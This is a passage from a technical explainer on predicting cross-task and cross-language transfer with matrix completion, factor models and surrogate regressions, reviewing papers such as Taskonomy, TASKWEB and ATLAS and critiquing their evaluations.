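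Their error bound gets worse as f becomes steeper. With a sharp threshold, a yes looks the same whether the push towards a behavior was barely strong enough or overwhelming, so the answers contain less information about M. The earlier example of 100 pushes and 100 resistances is the extreme case.

### How many entries are enough

Candès and Recht proved that nuclear-norm minimization usually recovers a low-rank matrix exactly. For a typical n-by-n matrix of rank r, it succeeds with very high probability when the number of known entries m satisfies

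m ≥ C · n^1.2 · r · log n

where C is a fixed constant and r isn't too large. For higher ranks the exponent rises to 1.25. The share of the table that must be known therefore shrinks as the table grows. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, showed that any method needs on the order of n · r · log n entries, so there isn't much room to do better.

The theorem leaves C unspecified, which makes it useless for planning an experiment. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, gives a version with explicit constants. For n₁ rows and n₂ columns, where n₂ is the larger number, it requires

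m ≥ 32 · μ · r · (n₁ + n₂) · β · log²(2n₂)

Here μ is at least 1 and measures how concentrated the matrix is, and β, which must exceed 1, sets the chance of success. For a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 2, the formula requires about 359,000 entries even with μ equal to 1 and β just above 1, but the matrix has only 10,000. A square matrix of rank 2 needs more than about 13,300 rows before the formula requires fewer entries than the matrix contains.

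The guarantee gives a sufficient condition, so completion may work with far fewer known entries. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 2 has 396 free parameters, so fewer than 396 known entries can't determine it. For a matrix of this size, the guarantee doesn't cover cases with between 396 and 10,000 known entries. It also assumes that the known entries are exact.

Even for large matrices, the theorem requires that the known cells be a random sample in which every cell is equally likely to appear, and that the matrix's information be spread across many cells. A table of zeros with a single 1 has rank one, but Candès and Recht note that a sample of 90 percent of its cells would contain only zeros 10 percent of the time.

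They measure this concentration with a number called coherence:

coherence = (n ÷ r) × (largest share of any one row that lies in the factors' space)

A share of 1 means that a combination of the factors can single out that row completely. Coherence ranges from 1, when the factors involve all rows equally, to n ÷ r. The same definition applies to columns. A 100-by-100 table of ones has a coherence of 1. Changing one entry to 20, as in an earlier example, raises the rank to 2 and the coherence to 50, the maximum for that rank. The sample size required by Recht's theorem grows at least in proportion to coherence.

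### Why transfer matrices don't meet the conditions

Transfer matrices often lack whole rows, and Candès and Recht show that no method can recover even a rank-one matrix without at least one entry in every row and column. Researchers' choices also affect which entries are missing. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, but less popular combinations are mostly blank. Researchers testing for a harmful behavior presumably look first where they expect to find it, leaving out the cases where it would be surprising.

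Saha and colleagues hid entries of 12 public datasets in different ways and used Soft-Impute to predict them. Its typical error was 0.69 standard deviations when the hidden cells were random and 2.19 when a cell's own value affected its chance of being hidden. Part of the increase arises because the error is measured in standard deviations of the hidden values alone, which are smaller when those values are similar. But values unlike any in the sample are also harder to predict.

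Some theorems allow the observed entries to be sampled less regularly. Bhaskar and Javanmard cover certain patterns in which some groups of rows and columns share more observed entries than others, but still require the same number of observed entries in every row. *Relative Error Bound Analysis for Nuclear Norm Regularized Matrix Completion* (2015) lists extensions to coherent matrices and to side information.

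Transfer matrices are also likely to be concentrated, with large values in scattered cells, because a task can affect itself strongly and a behavior can appear in one unexpected place.

### Choosing the number of factors

Adding factors never worsens the best fit to the known entries, so we can't use that fit to choose the number of factors. The usual test is to hide some known entries, complete the table with one factor, then two, then three, and compare the errors on the hidden entries. The same test works for choosing λ or the kind of model.

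In the small table, suppose we also hide source 2's effect on target C. The rank-one fit predicts 8, which is correct, while the additive fit predicts 5.5. This result favors the rank-one fit, but it tests only one cell.

A larger matrix gives more reliable results, but they apply only to missing entries like the ones that were hidden. If a hidden entry's row still has thirty known entries, the row can support several factors. For a new source with two seed entries, the best number of factors may be one or zero.

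### Choosing what to measure next

If each test costs money, it makes sense to choose the seed entries for a new row carefully. Saha and colleagues compare random choice with two rules from a 2026 software release by Alexander Smola. Both rules pick one column at a time, using correlations between columns in earlier rows.

The entropy rule picks the column that is hardest to predict from those already chosen. For standardized scores, the uncertainty left in column j is

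1 − rⱼᵀ R⁻¹ rⱼ

where R holds the correlations among the chosen columns and rⱼ their correlations with column j. The mutual-information rule instead picks the column that reveals the most about the columns still unmeasured.

Suppose four exams have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and a fifth test, for some harmful behavior, is unrelated to them. After one exam, the uncertainty is 0.19 for each of the other three and 1 for the harmful behavior, so the entropy rule selects the harmful-behavior test next. The mutual-information rule selects a second exam, because the harmful-behavior test gives no information about the exams. The mutual-information rule is better for estimating a general profile from few tests, but in a safety check it would leave out the harmful-behavior test, whose result the exams can't predict.

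Neither rule can decide which new source to train on, since without entries there are no correlations to compute.

### Predicting a row with no entries

One way to use side information in a cold start is inductive matrix completion, which replaces the free scores of each row and column with features that someone can compute in advance. In the notation of *Inferring phenotypes from substance use via collaborative matrix completion*, the model is

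F = Xᵀ G Y + noise

The method completes a table F using X, which lists the features of every row, and Y, which lists the features of every column. It learns only G, a small matrix with one number for each pair of a row feature and a column feature. In one paper's simulation, a 200-by-200 table has 15 features per row and 20 per column, so G has 300 numbers while the table has 40,000. The method can fill in a new row or column from its features alone.

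Suppose the three sources in the small table are training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 examples, and size is the only row feature. Each effect in the table equals the set's size in thousands multiplied by 2, 1 or 4, depending on the target. The model then predicts effects of 8, 4 and 16 for a set of 4,000 examples before anyone trains on it. If the larger sets also contained more medical text, and that text caused the effects rather than size, the predictions could be badly wrong, and no one could tell from the table.

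The number of sources limits how many features the model can use. With 20 sources and 50 features per source, the features can match any pattern across the 20 rows by chance. This is true even if the table has 100,000 columns, because extra columns only add measurements of the same 20 sources.

Koren and colleagues compute each user's scores by adding a personal part, learned from that user's ratings, to a part for each known attribute, such as age group. A new user's scores depend only on the attributes at first, and the personal part gains influence as ratings come in. A transfer model could handle a new source the same way, using side information before the training run and seed entries after it.

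### A model trained to complete matrices

The methods so far are fitted from scratch to each new table. In October 2026 Saha and colleagues released MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters that was trained to complete matrices on more than a million artificial examples. Some of these matrices had exactly low rank, others had singular values that fell off slowly, and the hidden cells followed both random and structured patterns. In most of the examples, some rows or columns had especially few visible entries, which is closer to the case of a new source with seeds.

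MatrixFormer treats each cell as a unit of input, much as a language model treats a word. Each of its eight layers passes information between the cells of a row and then between the cells of a column. The model outputs a probability distribution for every missing cell and uses the mean as its prediction. It needs no further training to fill in a new matrix. On artificial low-rank matrices with 60 percent of the cells hidden, the researchers could recover the true factor scores from the network's internal states, though less accurately as the rank rose.

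In the benchmark-score test, rows were models and columns were benchmarks. Saha and colleagues set aside a tenth of the models at a time, revealed their scores on up to 15 benchmarks and predicted their other scores. The errors below are for predictions from 15 benchmarks chosen by the mutual-information rule. An error of 1 equals one standard deviation of a benchmark's scores.

| Score matrix | Models × benchmarks | Share filled | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
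|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Merged | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer did better than kernel ridge on the two sparse matrices and slightly worse on the two dense ones. About two thirds of its lead on the Merged matrix came from one of the ten groups of models, where a single extreme score raised kernel ridge's error. Without that group, MatrixFormer's error was 0.602 and kernel ridge's was 0.637. On BenchPress, an earlier version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, kernel ridge did about as badly as predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer's error there was still 0.9 standard deviations, partly because many of the 15 chosen scores were missing.

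The test leaves out alternating least squares, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose for this kind of data, so it doesn't show that MatrixFormer is the best available predictor. Saha and colleagues also didn't try MatrixFormer on a transfer matrix. Pretraining seems likely to help most on tables with tens of sources and many gaps, but MatrixFormer's only input is the numbers in the table, so a new source still needs seed entries.

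## Predicting transfer from one dataset or language to another

In sequential transfer, researchers first train a model on a source. They then either test it on a target without further training, or train it on the target too and check whether the source training helped. Most early transfer matrices measure how much the source training helped in the second case, because people with a small dataset wanted to know which larger dataset to train on first.

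Some studies only describe these matrices. They factor a complete matrix, which shows how well a few patterns summarize the measured effects. Testing prediction requires hiding some of the effects and comparing the model's error on them with that of a simple baseline. Few studies of sequential transfer have done this, and those that did relied more on side information than on low-rank structure.

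### Measuring pairs of tasks

*Taskonomy* (2018) built a transfer matrix for about 25 vision tasks, such as recognizing objects or estimating depth, on images of indoor scenes. It trained a separate network for each task and measured how well each network could be adapted to the other tasks. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this took 47,886 GPU hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU.

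The raw losses couldn't go into one table because each task has its own scale. Stretching each task's losses to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, since nobody knows how much better a result looks when its loss falls by a given amount. *Taskonomy* instead held a tournament among the sources for each target. Suppose source A gives a better result than source B on 80 percent of test images. The ratio of wins is 4 for A against B and ¼ for B against A:

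| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | ¼ | 1 |

The main eigenvector of this small matrix is proportional to (4, 1), so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2. With more sources, the eigenvector gives the scores that best fit all the ratios together. Each target's scores form one column of the final matrix.

This makes the columns comparable but discards the size of the effects. A source that wins narrowly on 80 percent of images gets the same score as one that wins by a wide margin on the same share. A target that every source helps can also have the same column as a target that every source harms. Completing such a matrix could show which source to prefer, but not whether to use any of them.

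Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, kept the sizes. They used 33 language datasets, 11 each for classifying text, answering questions and labeling the words of a sentence. They trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on a source and then on a target, and computed

gain = (score with the source first − score without it) ÷ score without it

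When the source and target both had their full datasets, the best source of the same type as the target raised the target's score by an average of 5.4 percent. When the target had only 1,000 training examples, the average gain was 47.0 percent. Both figures use the best of ten sources for each target, chosen after the results were known, so they overstate the gain from choosing a source in advance.

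The amount of data also changed which sources were best. MNLI and SNLI, two large datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, were the best sources for seven of the 11 classification targets when all datasets were full size. They were best for four when only the targets were small, and for two when the sources were small as well. A matrix measured with plenty of data may therefore predict transfer poorly when the same tasks have little data.

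### Describing a matrix with four components

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) looked for latent factors directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, separately on nine datasets and tested each fine-tuned model on ten. The table shows part of the resulting matrix, as changes in accuracy from the original model, rounded to whole percentage points.

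| Trained on | Grade-school math | Code | Flipkart reviews | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (math) | 35 | −1 | −17 | −10 | −2 |
| Magicoder (code) | 9 | 8 | 7 | −4 | 0 |
| Flipkart reviews | 5 | 0 | 29 | 7 | 26 |
| Amazon reviews | 3 | 1 | −24 | 29 | 18 |
| IMDB reviews | 3 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 40 |

The matrix is far from symmetric. Training on code helped with math, but training on math didn't help with code. The Flipkart and Amazon datasets both contain product reviews, yet training on Amazon lowered the Flipkart score by 24 points.

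Krishna and colleagues looked for latent factors using principal component analysis, which first subtracts each column's average. They also divided each column by its standard deviation and added rows for the original model and for a smaller model that saw a few worked examples. The first four components of the resulting 11-by-10 matrix explained about 75 percent of the variance. The researchers named them reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers.

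This is weak evidence of low rank because the matrix is small. Four components would explain about 80 percent of a table of random numbers of the same size, so the measured matrix is, if anything, less concentrated than noise. This is probably because each column's highest score belongs to the model trained on that task, as in the earlier example where every source helps only itself.

The arithmetic component, for example, mostly reproduces one cell of the matrix, so it can't help predict the others. It is named mainly for its large weight on Goat, a dataset of sums with large numbers. The model trained on Goat scored 24.65 percent on it, while all the others scored between 5 and 10, so that cell accounts for 87 percent of the column's variance.

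Krishna and colleagues hid no entries and tested no baseline, but their published scores are complete enough to try it. Hiding each of the 90 changes in accuracy in turn and predicting it from the others gives these typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points:

| Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.6 |
| Average change on that target | 15.8 |
| Additive baseline | 16.8 |

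The additive baseline does worse than assuming that fine-tuning changes nothing. This is partly because of the ten cells where a model is tested on its own task, which account for about half of the squared change. But even without them, guessing the average change on a target is no better than guessing zero. A low-rank model might still beat all three predictors, but it would have to be tested in the same way.

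Much of what remains comes from the Flipkart column, which accounts for about three quarters of the squared change between different datasets. The cause may be that models tend to predict certain labels. Flipkart's reviews are 81 percent positive, 14 percent negative and 5 percent neutral. The model trained on MNLI scored 5.85 percent, about what it would get by always predicting "neutral", which is also one of MNLI's labels.

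Two other experiments by Krishna and colleagues show how easily a row can change. Training on a version of Flipkart with more negative reviews cut the score on IMDB from 77 to 58 percent. In a test of mislabeled data, the comparison model trained on correctly labeled Amazon reviews scored 16 percent on Flipkart, compared with 40 percent in the main matrix. A prediction for "Amazon reviews" may therefore fail for another sample or another run.

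### Completing a matrix to group tasks

Matrix completion itself had reached language tasks years earlier. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse Few-Shot Text Classification with Multiple Metrics*, wanted to sort tasks into groups whose members help one another, so that a new task with few examples could borrow from the right groups. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on each task, freeze the part that turns text into numbers, and measure how well that part works for other tasks.
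2. Give a pair of tasks a 1 if each helps the other clearly more than the average source does, and a 0 if each helps clearly less. "Clearly" means by more than half a standard deviation. Leave all other pairs blank.
3. Fill in the blanks with a low-rank matrix.
4. Sort the tasks into groups using the completed matrix.

The third step splits the known entries into a low-rank part X and a part E that is mostly zeros:

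minimize (nuclear norm of X) + λ × (sum of the absolute values in E), with X + E equal to every known entry

E holds the occasional wrong 0 or 1, so that one bad measurement doesn't distort the groups. This makes sense for grouping tasks, but it would be risky for predicting harm, because a real but isolated effect would look like an error and end up in E.

Low rank follows here from how Yu and colleagues define similarity, since perfectly grouped tasks give one factor per group. The actual transfer scores need not have low rank. The second step drops the sizes of the effects and all pairs whose two directions disagree, which removes most of what would make the scores hard to predict. If the two directions were unrelated and the scores were normally distributed, only about 19 percent of pairs would get a 0 or a 1. The recovery theorem also requires entries to be missing at random, but here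 the scores determine which entries are blank.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to 57 tasks of judging product reviews and 165 tasks of recognizing what a user wants from a dialog system. They judged it by accuracy on new tasks:

| New tasks | With groups | Same method without groups | One classifier per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 on product reviews | 83.1% | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| 10 on user requests | 37.6% | 34.4% | 34.5% |

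Grouping helped, but this doesn't show the completed entries were right. On product reviews, groups from an older method that doesn't complete a matrix reached 82.7 percent, less than half a point lower.

In the longer version of the work, *Robust Task Clustering for Deep and Diverse Multi-Task and Few-Shot Learning*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2017) grouped 1,491 tasks using a much sparser matrix, with only 100,000 of 2.2 million entries (4.5 percent) measured. Training one model per group gave 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 66.4 percent for one model trained on everything. They took this as confirmation of a theorem that about n · log² n correct entries are enough to recover the matrix. But the theorem contains an unspecified constant, and they didn't compare any completed entry with a measured one. Rough groups might have given the same improvement even if the matrix was recovered poorly.

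### Choosing a source for a new target

Someone with a new target usually has no entries in its column, which makes this a cold start. Vu and colleagues addressed it with side information, adapting a method from computer vision called Task2Vec. They first fine-tune BERT on a task. Then they compute, for each parameter θₖ,

Fₖ = average over the examples of (slope of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to θₖ)²

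A large value for a parameter means that the task is sensitive to it. The list of values describes the task, and two tasks count as similar if the cosine between their lists is high. The sources most similar to the target come first in the ranking. A simpler version averages BERT's internal representations of the task's text and ignores the answers.

Squaring the slopes removes their signs, which determine whether one task helps or harms another in the first-order formula from an earlier section. The method therefore can't distinguish two tasks that pull the same parameters in opposite directions. The similarity also can't be negative and is the same whichever task is the source, so it can rank sources but can't predict negative transfer or asymmetry.

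Vu and colleagues checked where each ranking placed the source that had worked best. The table gives that source's average position among 32 sources, with full-size source datasets and 1,000 examples per target. In a random ranking, its average position would be 16.5.

| Type of target | Largest dataset first | Text only | Squared slopes | Text and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
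| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Word labeling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The side information helps, but much of its advantage seems to come from identifying the target's task type. When Vu and colleagues ranked only the ten sources of the target's own type, the combined method gave the best source an average rank of 2.2 for question answering, compared with 2.3 when ranking by dataset size. For classification, the average ranks were 3.3 and 3.8. The gap remained large only for word labeling, at 2.7 against 4.3.

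Their baselines also leave out the most informative simple one, which is to rank sources by how much they helped earlier targets. The additive baseline does the same thing when used to choose a source, because the target's offset is the same for every source and so the ranking is the same for every target. A method must beat that fixed ranking to show that it has learned something about particular pairs.

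Other researchers have used side information to predict the *Taskonomy* matrix. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) compares how trained networks represent the same images, which avoids the transfer runs but still requires a trained network for every task. *Task2Box* (2024) represents each task as a box to capture asymmetry. A small box can lie entirely inside a large one while filling only a fraction of it, so the relation between two tasks can differ by direction. *Task2Box* measures success by the rank correlation between predicted and measured scores, which suits a matrix whose entries came from rankings.

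### Estimates through intermediate tasks

If task A helps B and B helps C, A may well help C. Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 22 language tasks in *TASKWEB*. They trained a model on a source task and then on 1,000 examples of a target task, using eight random seeds for each of seven combinations of model and training method, and ran about 25,000 transfers in total.

The effect of transfer from A to B was almost no help in predicting the effect from B to A. The two effects had the same sign in only 97 of 210 pairs, slightly less than half. Chains of positive effects looked more useful for prediction. When the scores for A to B and B to C both exceeded 0.01, transfer from A to C was positive 88 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.04, this rose to 97 percent.

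But such chains don't require any special link between the three tasks. If A strongly helps B and B helps C, then A is probably a good source in general and C is probably easy to help. The additive baseline would therefore also predict that A helps C, whatever B is.

The same issue affects their prediction method, TaskShop. For a new target t with at most 32 examples, it estimates the effect of source s as

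λ × average over p of [T(s→p) + F(p→t)] ÷ 2 + (1 − λ) × F(s→t)

Here p runs over the other source tasks, T is a measured transfer score, F is a similarity computed from text, and λ is a weight tuned on another task. The formula appears to follow paths from s through p to t. But the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the first term splits into two parts:

½ × (average measured effect of s on other tasks) + ½ × (average similarity of other tasks to t)

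The second part is nearly the same for every source, so it hardly affects their order. TaskShop therefore ranks sources by how much each one has helped other tasks on average and how similar its text is to the target's. Kim and colleagues suggest that the measured scores work because they capture how well a source transfers to tasks that resemble the target, but their formula gives every intermediate task the same weight. Multiplying T by F instead of adding them would give more weight to a source's effect on similar tasks.

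Kim and colleagues tested TaskShop by hiding all the measured scores of one target at a time. They compared it with the two similarity measures it builds on. One compares text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the other uses a language model to judge whether two tasks are alike. NDCG measures the quality of the whole ranking, giving most weight to the top, and a perfect ranking scores 100. Regret is the performance lost by using the five top-ranked sources instead of the five best.

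| Method | NDCG | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 64.5 | 4.11 |
| TaskShop with text embeddings | 71.5 | 2.66 |
| Language model's judgment | 56.7 | 3.67 |
| TaskShop with language model's judgment | 59.7 | 2.73 |

TaskShop predicted entries that were hidden from it, and using measured transfer improved its predictions. The improvement with text embeddings was 14 points on commonsense questions but close to zero on paraphrases and on word meaning. Neither comparison method uses measured transfer, so the test doesn't show whether TaskShop would beat a ranking by average past effect alone.

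The predictions were still useful in practice, because it is possible to choose a good set of five sources despite many errors in the individual entries. Kim and colleagues trained a larger model on the five sources that TaskShop ranked highest for each target. It averaged 60.7 percent on 11 targets, compared with 60.9 percent when trained on the five sources with the best measured scores and 58.2 percent when trained on all available sources.

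### Transfer between languages

Matrix methods suit languages because researchers can run the same task in many of them and have a lot of side information, such as family, script and the amount of available text. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) fits regressions to records of past experiments, each describing a training dataset and the resulting score. The regressions then estimate scores for untested language pairs, and they beat all the baselines in the paper's comparison. They predict a score rather than a change in score, so part of their success may come from learning which languages are hard.

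Factorization can also generate a model's parameters. *Parameter Space Factorization for Zero-Shot Learning across Tasks and Languages* (2020) does this by learning latent factors for tasks and languages and combining them. For example, after training on labeled names in one language and part-of-speech tags in others, the method can produce a part-of-speech tagger for the first language. On task-language combinations without training data, the generated models did better, on average across languages, than four other ways of transferring from known combinations. This result supports a shared structure across tasks and languages, but it doesn't show how accurately a matrix of transfer scores could be completed.

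The largest recent matrix covers 38 languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models with 2 billion parameters on one language alone or on an equal mix of two. Their main score therefore measures joint training, but they estimated most of it from sequential training. For a target language, let d be 42 billion tokens (pieces of words), and note the loss that a model reaches after training on d tokens of that language alone. The score is

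(2d − tokens the two-language model needs to reach the same loss) ÷ d

A score of 0 means the second language neither helped nor hurt, since half of the 2d tokens are in the target language. The score is 0.5 if the two-language model needs 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

A complete matrix for the 38 languages would have taken 703 two-language runs. Longpre and colleagues made 45, which cover every pair among ten languages and give 90 scores, one for each direction. To estimate the rest, they took a model already trained on more than 400 languages, fine-tuned it on each of the 38 separately, and measured the loss on all 38 each time. This gave a complete sequential matrix.

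They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to turn the sequential results into joint-training scores. It uses four numbers for each pair:

- how much the source language improves when the model trains on it
- how much the target language improves when the model trains on it
- the difference between the two
- how much the target's loss changes when the model trains on the source

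This approach uses one transfer matrix as side information to predict another, and it makes no assumption about rank. Longpre and colleagues hid a fifth of the 90 scores at a time and predicted them with the forest model, which explained 85 percent of the variance in the hidden scores. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.88.

That is a strong result for missing cells among familiar languages. But both languages in each hidden pair also appear in many of the visible pairs, and the first two numbers are fixed for each language. The forest can use those numbers to tell languages apart and learn how each one generally behaves, much as the additive baseline does. Longpre and colleagues don't report results for that baseline.

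Most of the published matrix is harder to predict. Of its 1,406 pairs of different languages, 90 have measurements, 560 combine one of the ten measured languages with a new one, and 756, more than half, combine two new languages. The ten measured languages also have large or medium amounts of text, while some of the new ones have very little. A fairer test would hide all the scores of one or two languages at a time.

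Longpre and colleagues report from the matrix that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language they considered, but neither is among the ten languages measured, so the scores behind this finding are all predictions. A random forest also can't predict a value outside the range of its training data, so it would understate any interference worse than the worst of the 90 measurements.

They also found no overall relation between the scores for the two directions of a pair (correlation −0.11), although languages that share both a family and a script were fairly symmetric. Some of the asymmetry could come from the forest, because most of these scores are predictions too, and one of the forest's inputs, the difference between source and target, changes sign when the direction is reversed. The lack of a relation is more believable because Kim and colleagues, who measured both directions for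 every pair, also found little relation.

A separate test by Longpre and colleagues on new mixtures of languages gives better evidence that particular pairs matter. They fitted a formula for a language's loss to models trained on one language, on two, or on the full set of more than 400, then used it to predict the loss for other mixtures. The formula explained 66 percent of the variance with all the other languages treated as interchangeable, and 82 percent with separate weights for the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target.

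## Predicting interference when several tasks are trained together

In multitask learning, a model learns several tasks at once. The tasks usually share most of the network, and each has its own small output layer, so an update for one task changes parameters that the others use. Some tasks do better than they would if trained alone, and others do worse. Researchers call the harm "interference" or "negative transfer".

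A table of these effects needs a row for every set of tasks that someone might train together and a column for each target task. Each entry is the change in the target's performance compared with training on that target alone. With n tasks there are 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one, which comes to 32 for five tasks, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100.

The table has only n columns, so its rank can't exceed n, but this bound doesn't help fill it in because nearly every row is blank. A set of tasks that nobody has trained on is a cold-start row, and the only side information available without further work is the list of tasks in the set. To use that list, a method has to assume something about how the effects of individual tasks combine.

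### Averaging over pairs

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, measured a complete table for five vision tasks on the *Taskonomy* images by training a network on each of the 31 nonempty sets of tasks. The five tasks were labeling objects, estimating depth, finding the direction each surface faces (surface normals), detecting keypoints, and detecting edges. The team then repeated the experiment with a smaller network, with 5 percent of the data, and with a different group of five tasks.

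They also tested a shortcut that requires training only single tasks and pairs. If task A's loss is 0.1 when it trains with B and 0.5 when it trains with C, its predicted loss when all three train together is the average, 0.3. With 100 tasks, this takes 4,950 runs on pairs, which is a lot of compute but possible.

Standley and colleagues used these predictions to divide the tasks among several networks. In all four settings, their groups did about as well as groups chosen from the complete table. This is a lenient test, because with five tasks they had already trained more than half of the candidate networks, and a grouping can be good even if many of the predictions behind it are inaccurate.

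The effects of training pairs of tasks together were hard to predict. Some effects were general. Training with surface normals helped the other task in 15 of 16 networks, while performance on surface normals usually got worse. The additive baseline can represent general effects like these. But if we hide each of the 20 pair effects in turn and predict it from the rest, the baseline's typical error for the small network is 10.3 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for predicting no change. For the large network, the baseline does somewhat better than predicting no change, with a typical error of 26.0 points compared with 30.5. Five tasks are too few to test a more elaborate model.

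The effects also changed with the setup. The effects in the small network had almost no correlation with those in the large one (0.08), though the tasks and images were the same. The size of the single-task networks used for comparison also mattered. Standley and colleagues compared a pair's shared network with single-task networks of half the size, so that both options took the same amount of computation to run. For the small network, the average effect was −1.2 percent compared with these half-size networks and −7.6 percent compared with full-size ones.

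Sequential transfer also failed to predict the effects of joint training. The correlation between the two was slightly negative in all four settings, though each estimate is based on only ten pairs. Longpre and colleagues predicted joint training well from sequential results when the tasks were languages. The results may differ because their targets all had the same kind of loss and their method could learn how each language generally behaves.

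### How pairs can mispredict a triple

An invented example shows what averaging leaves out. Suppose a model has two shared parameters, and the loss on task A is their squared distance from the ideal point (0, 0). Training on A's small dataset alone would put the parameters at (2, 0), for a loss of 4. Training on B or C alone would put them at other points, and joint training puts them at the average of the points for the tasks involved.

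In the first case, B's point is (−2, 6) and C's is (−2, −6). In the second, both are at (−5, 0).

| Loss on task A | B and C pull in different directions | B and C pull in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 4 | 4 |
| With B | 9 | 2.25 |
| With C | 9 | 2.25 |
| With both, predicted by averaging | 9 | 2.25 |
| With both, predicted by adding the two changes | 14 | 0.5 |
| With both, actual | 0.44 | 7.11 |

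In the first case, B and C each hurt A, but together they help because their sideways pulls cancel. In the second, B and C each correct A's error when trained with A alone, but together they overcorrect. Both prediction rules get the direction of the effect wrong in both cases. Researchers call an effect that depends on the combination, and not just on the pairs, a higher-order interaction.

For a single small training step, the tasks in a group do not interact in their effect on the target. The change in the target's loss is then an inner product of gradients, and the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so the group's effect is exactly the average of its tasks' individual effects. Interactions come from the curvature of the loss, which matters more the further training moves the parameters.

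### Looking one step ahead

Measuring every pair is still slow, so Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, estimated the pair effects from a single run on all the tasks. At each step, they update the shared parameters using only task i, check what this does to task j on the same examples, and then restore the parameters. The score is

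affinity of i for j = 1 − (loss on j after the step ÷ loss on j before it)

If a training step on task i lowers the loss on task j from 2.0 to 1.9, the affinity of i for j is 0.05 (0.1/2.0). A negative value means the step made j worse. Averaging these values over the training run gives one affinity for each ordered pair of tasks, and averaging over partners gives a score for a larger group.

These measurements come from training all the tasks together, and training a smaller group would follow a different path. Fifty and colleagues note that, even for simple quadratic losses, a partner with higher affinity can leave the target task with a higher loss than a partner with lower affinity would.

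They tested the method on nine attributes of faces in photographs, having trained a model on each of the 511 possible sets of attributes. For each attribute, they compared the partner with the highest affinity to the partner that worked best. Averaged over the nine attributes, the highest-affinity partner improved accuracy by 1.8 percent relative to an average partner, and the best partner improved it by 2.9 percent. For one attribute, the highest-affinity partner was the worst available.

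Fifty and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the gains from the chosen partners and the gains from the best ones. This depends largely on a single attribute, which has a gain of 8.38 percent in both lists, and the correlation falls to 0.63 without it. Because the correlation doesn't compare predicted effects with actual ones, a high value doesn't show that the affinities predict individual pairs.

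The method chose groups well for the time it took. It found better groups of face attributes than averaging over measured pairs did, and it ran 22 times faster. On five *Taskonomy* tasks, each method did better than the other once. But the best groups depended on details of training. Groups that were best at twice the learning rate lost 1.2 to 3.2 percent of accuracy when used at the original rate.

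### Regression on random sets

Another approach measures tasks in the company of several others from the start. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, fit a simple formula, or surrogate, that stands in for the training runs:

1. Draw many random sets of source tasks, all of the same size, for example five.
2. Train a model on each set together with the target, and record the target's loss.
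3. Use linear regression to find one coefficient θᵢ for each source, so that the loss for a set is close to the sum of its members' coefficients.

The predicted loss for a new set S is then

sum of θᵢ over all sources i in S

A low coefficient marks a useful source. Repeating the procedure for other targets produces a source-by-target relevance matrix of these coefficients. Unlike a pair effect, a coefficient describes a source's average effect when other randomly chosen sources are also present.

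The coefficients apply only to sets of about the same size as those used to fit them. If every set of five tasks gives a loss of 1, each coefficient is 0.2, and the formula predicts a loss of 2 for every set of ten.

In one test, each task was to predict whether people in a particular US state earn more than $50,000. The dataset lists 51 states, so each target state had 50 possible sources. Li and colleagues trained on 400 of the 2.1 million possible sets of five sources, then predicted whether other sets would help or hurt the target. Their predictions had an average F1 score of 0.82 over four target states. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of real cases found. Across 16 targets from several kinds of data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.8.

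This is direct evidence that the surrogate can fill in unmeasured rows, and it did much better than averaging over pairs. The result also suggests that higher-order interactions were modest in these datasets, since the formula cannot represent them. Adding a coefficient for every pair of sources would capture some of these interactions, but 50 sources have 1,225 pairs, so the regression would need far more than 400 runs.

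However, the new sets contained only sources that had appeared in the training runs. A source that was in none of those runs has no coefficient, so the surrogate can't predict its effect. The method also doesn't assume that the relevance matrix has low rank. It fits each target separately, so data from one target doesn't reduce the number of runs another needs. A low-rank model might reduce that number if targets share a few patterns.

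### Replacing the training runs with gradients

The surrogate needs up to about eight training runs per source for each target. Grad-TAG, the 2024 method used earlier to check the straight-line approximation, avoids most of these runs. Li and colleagues train one model on all the tasks and compress its gradient for each training example. For any set of tasks, a logistic regression on these compressed gradients estimates the model's weights after fine-tuning on that set, and how well it would do on each task.

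The method can estimate pair effects this way, or a higher-order version of affinity:

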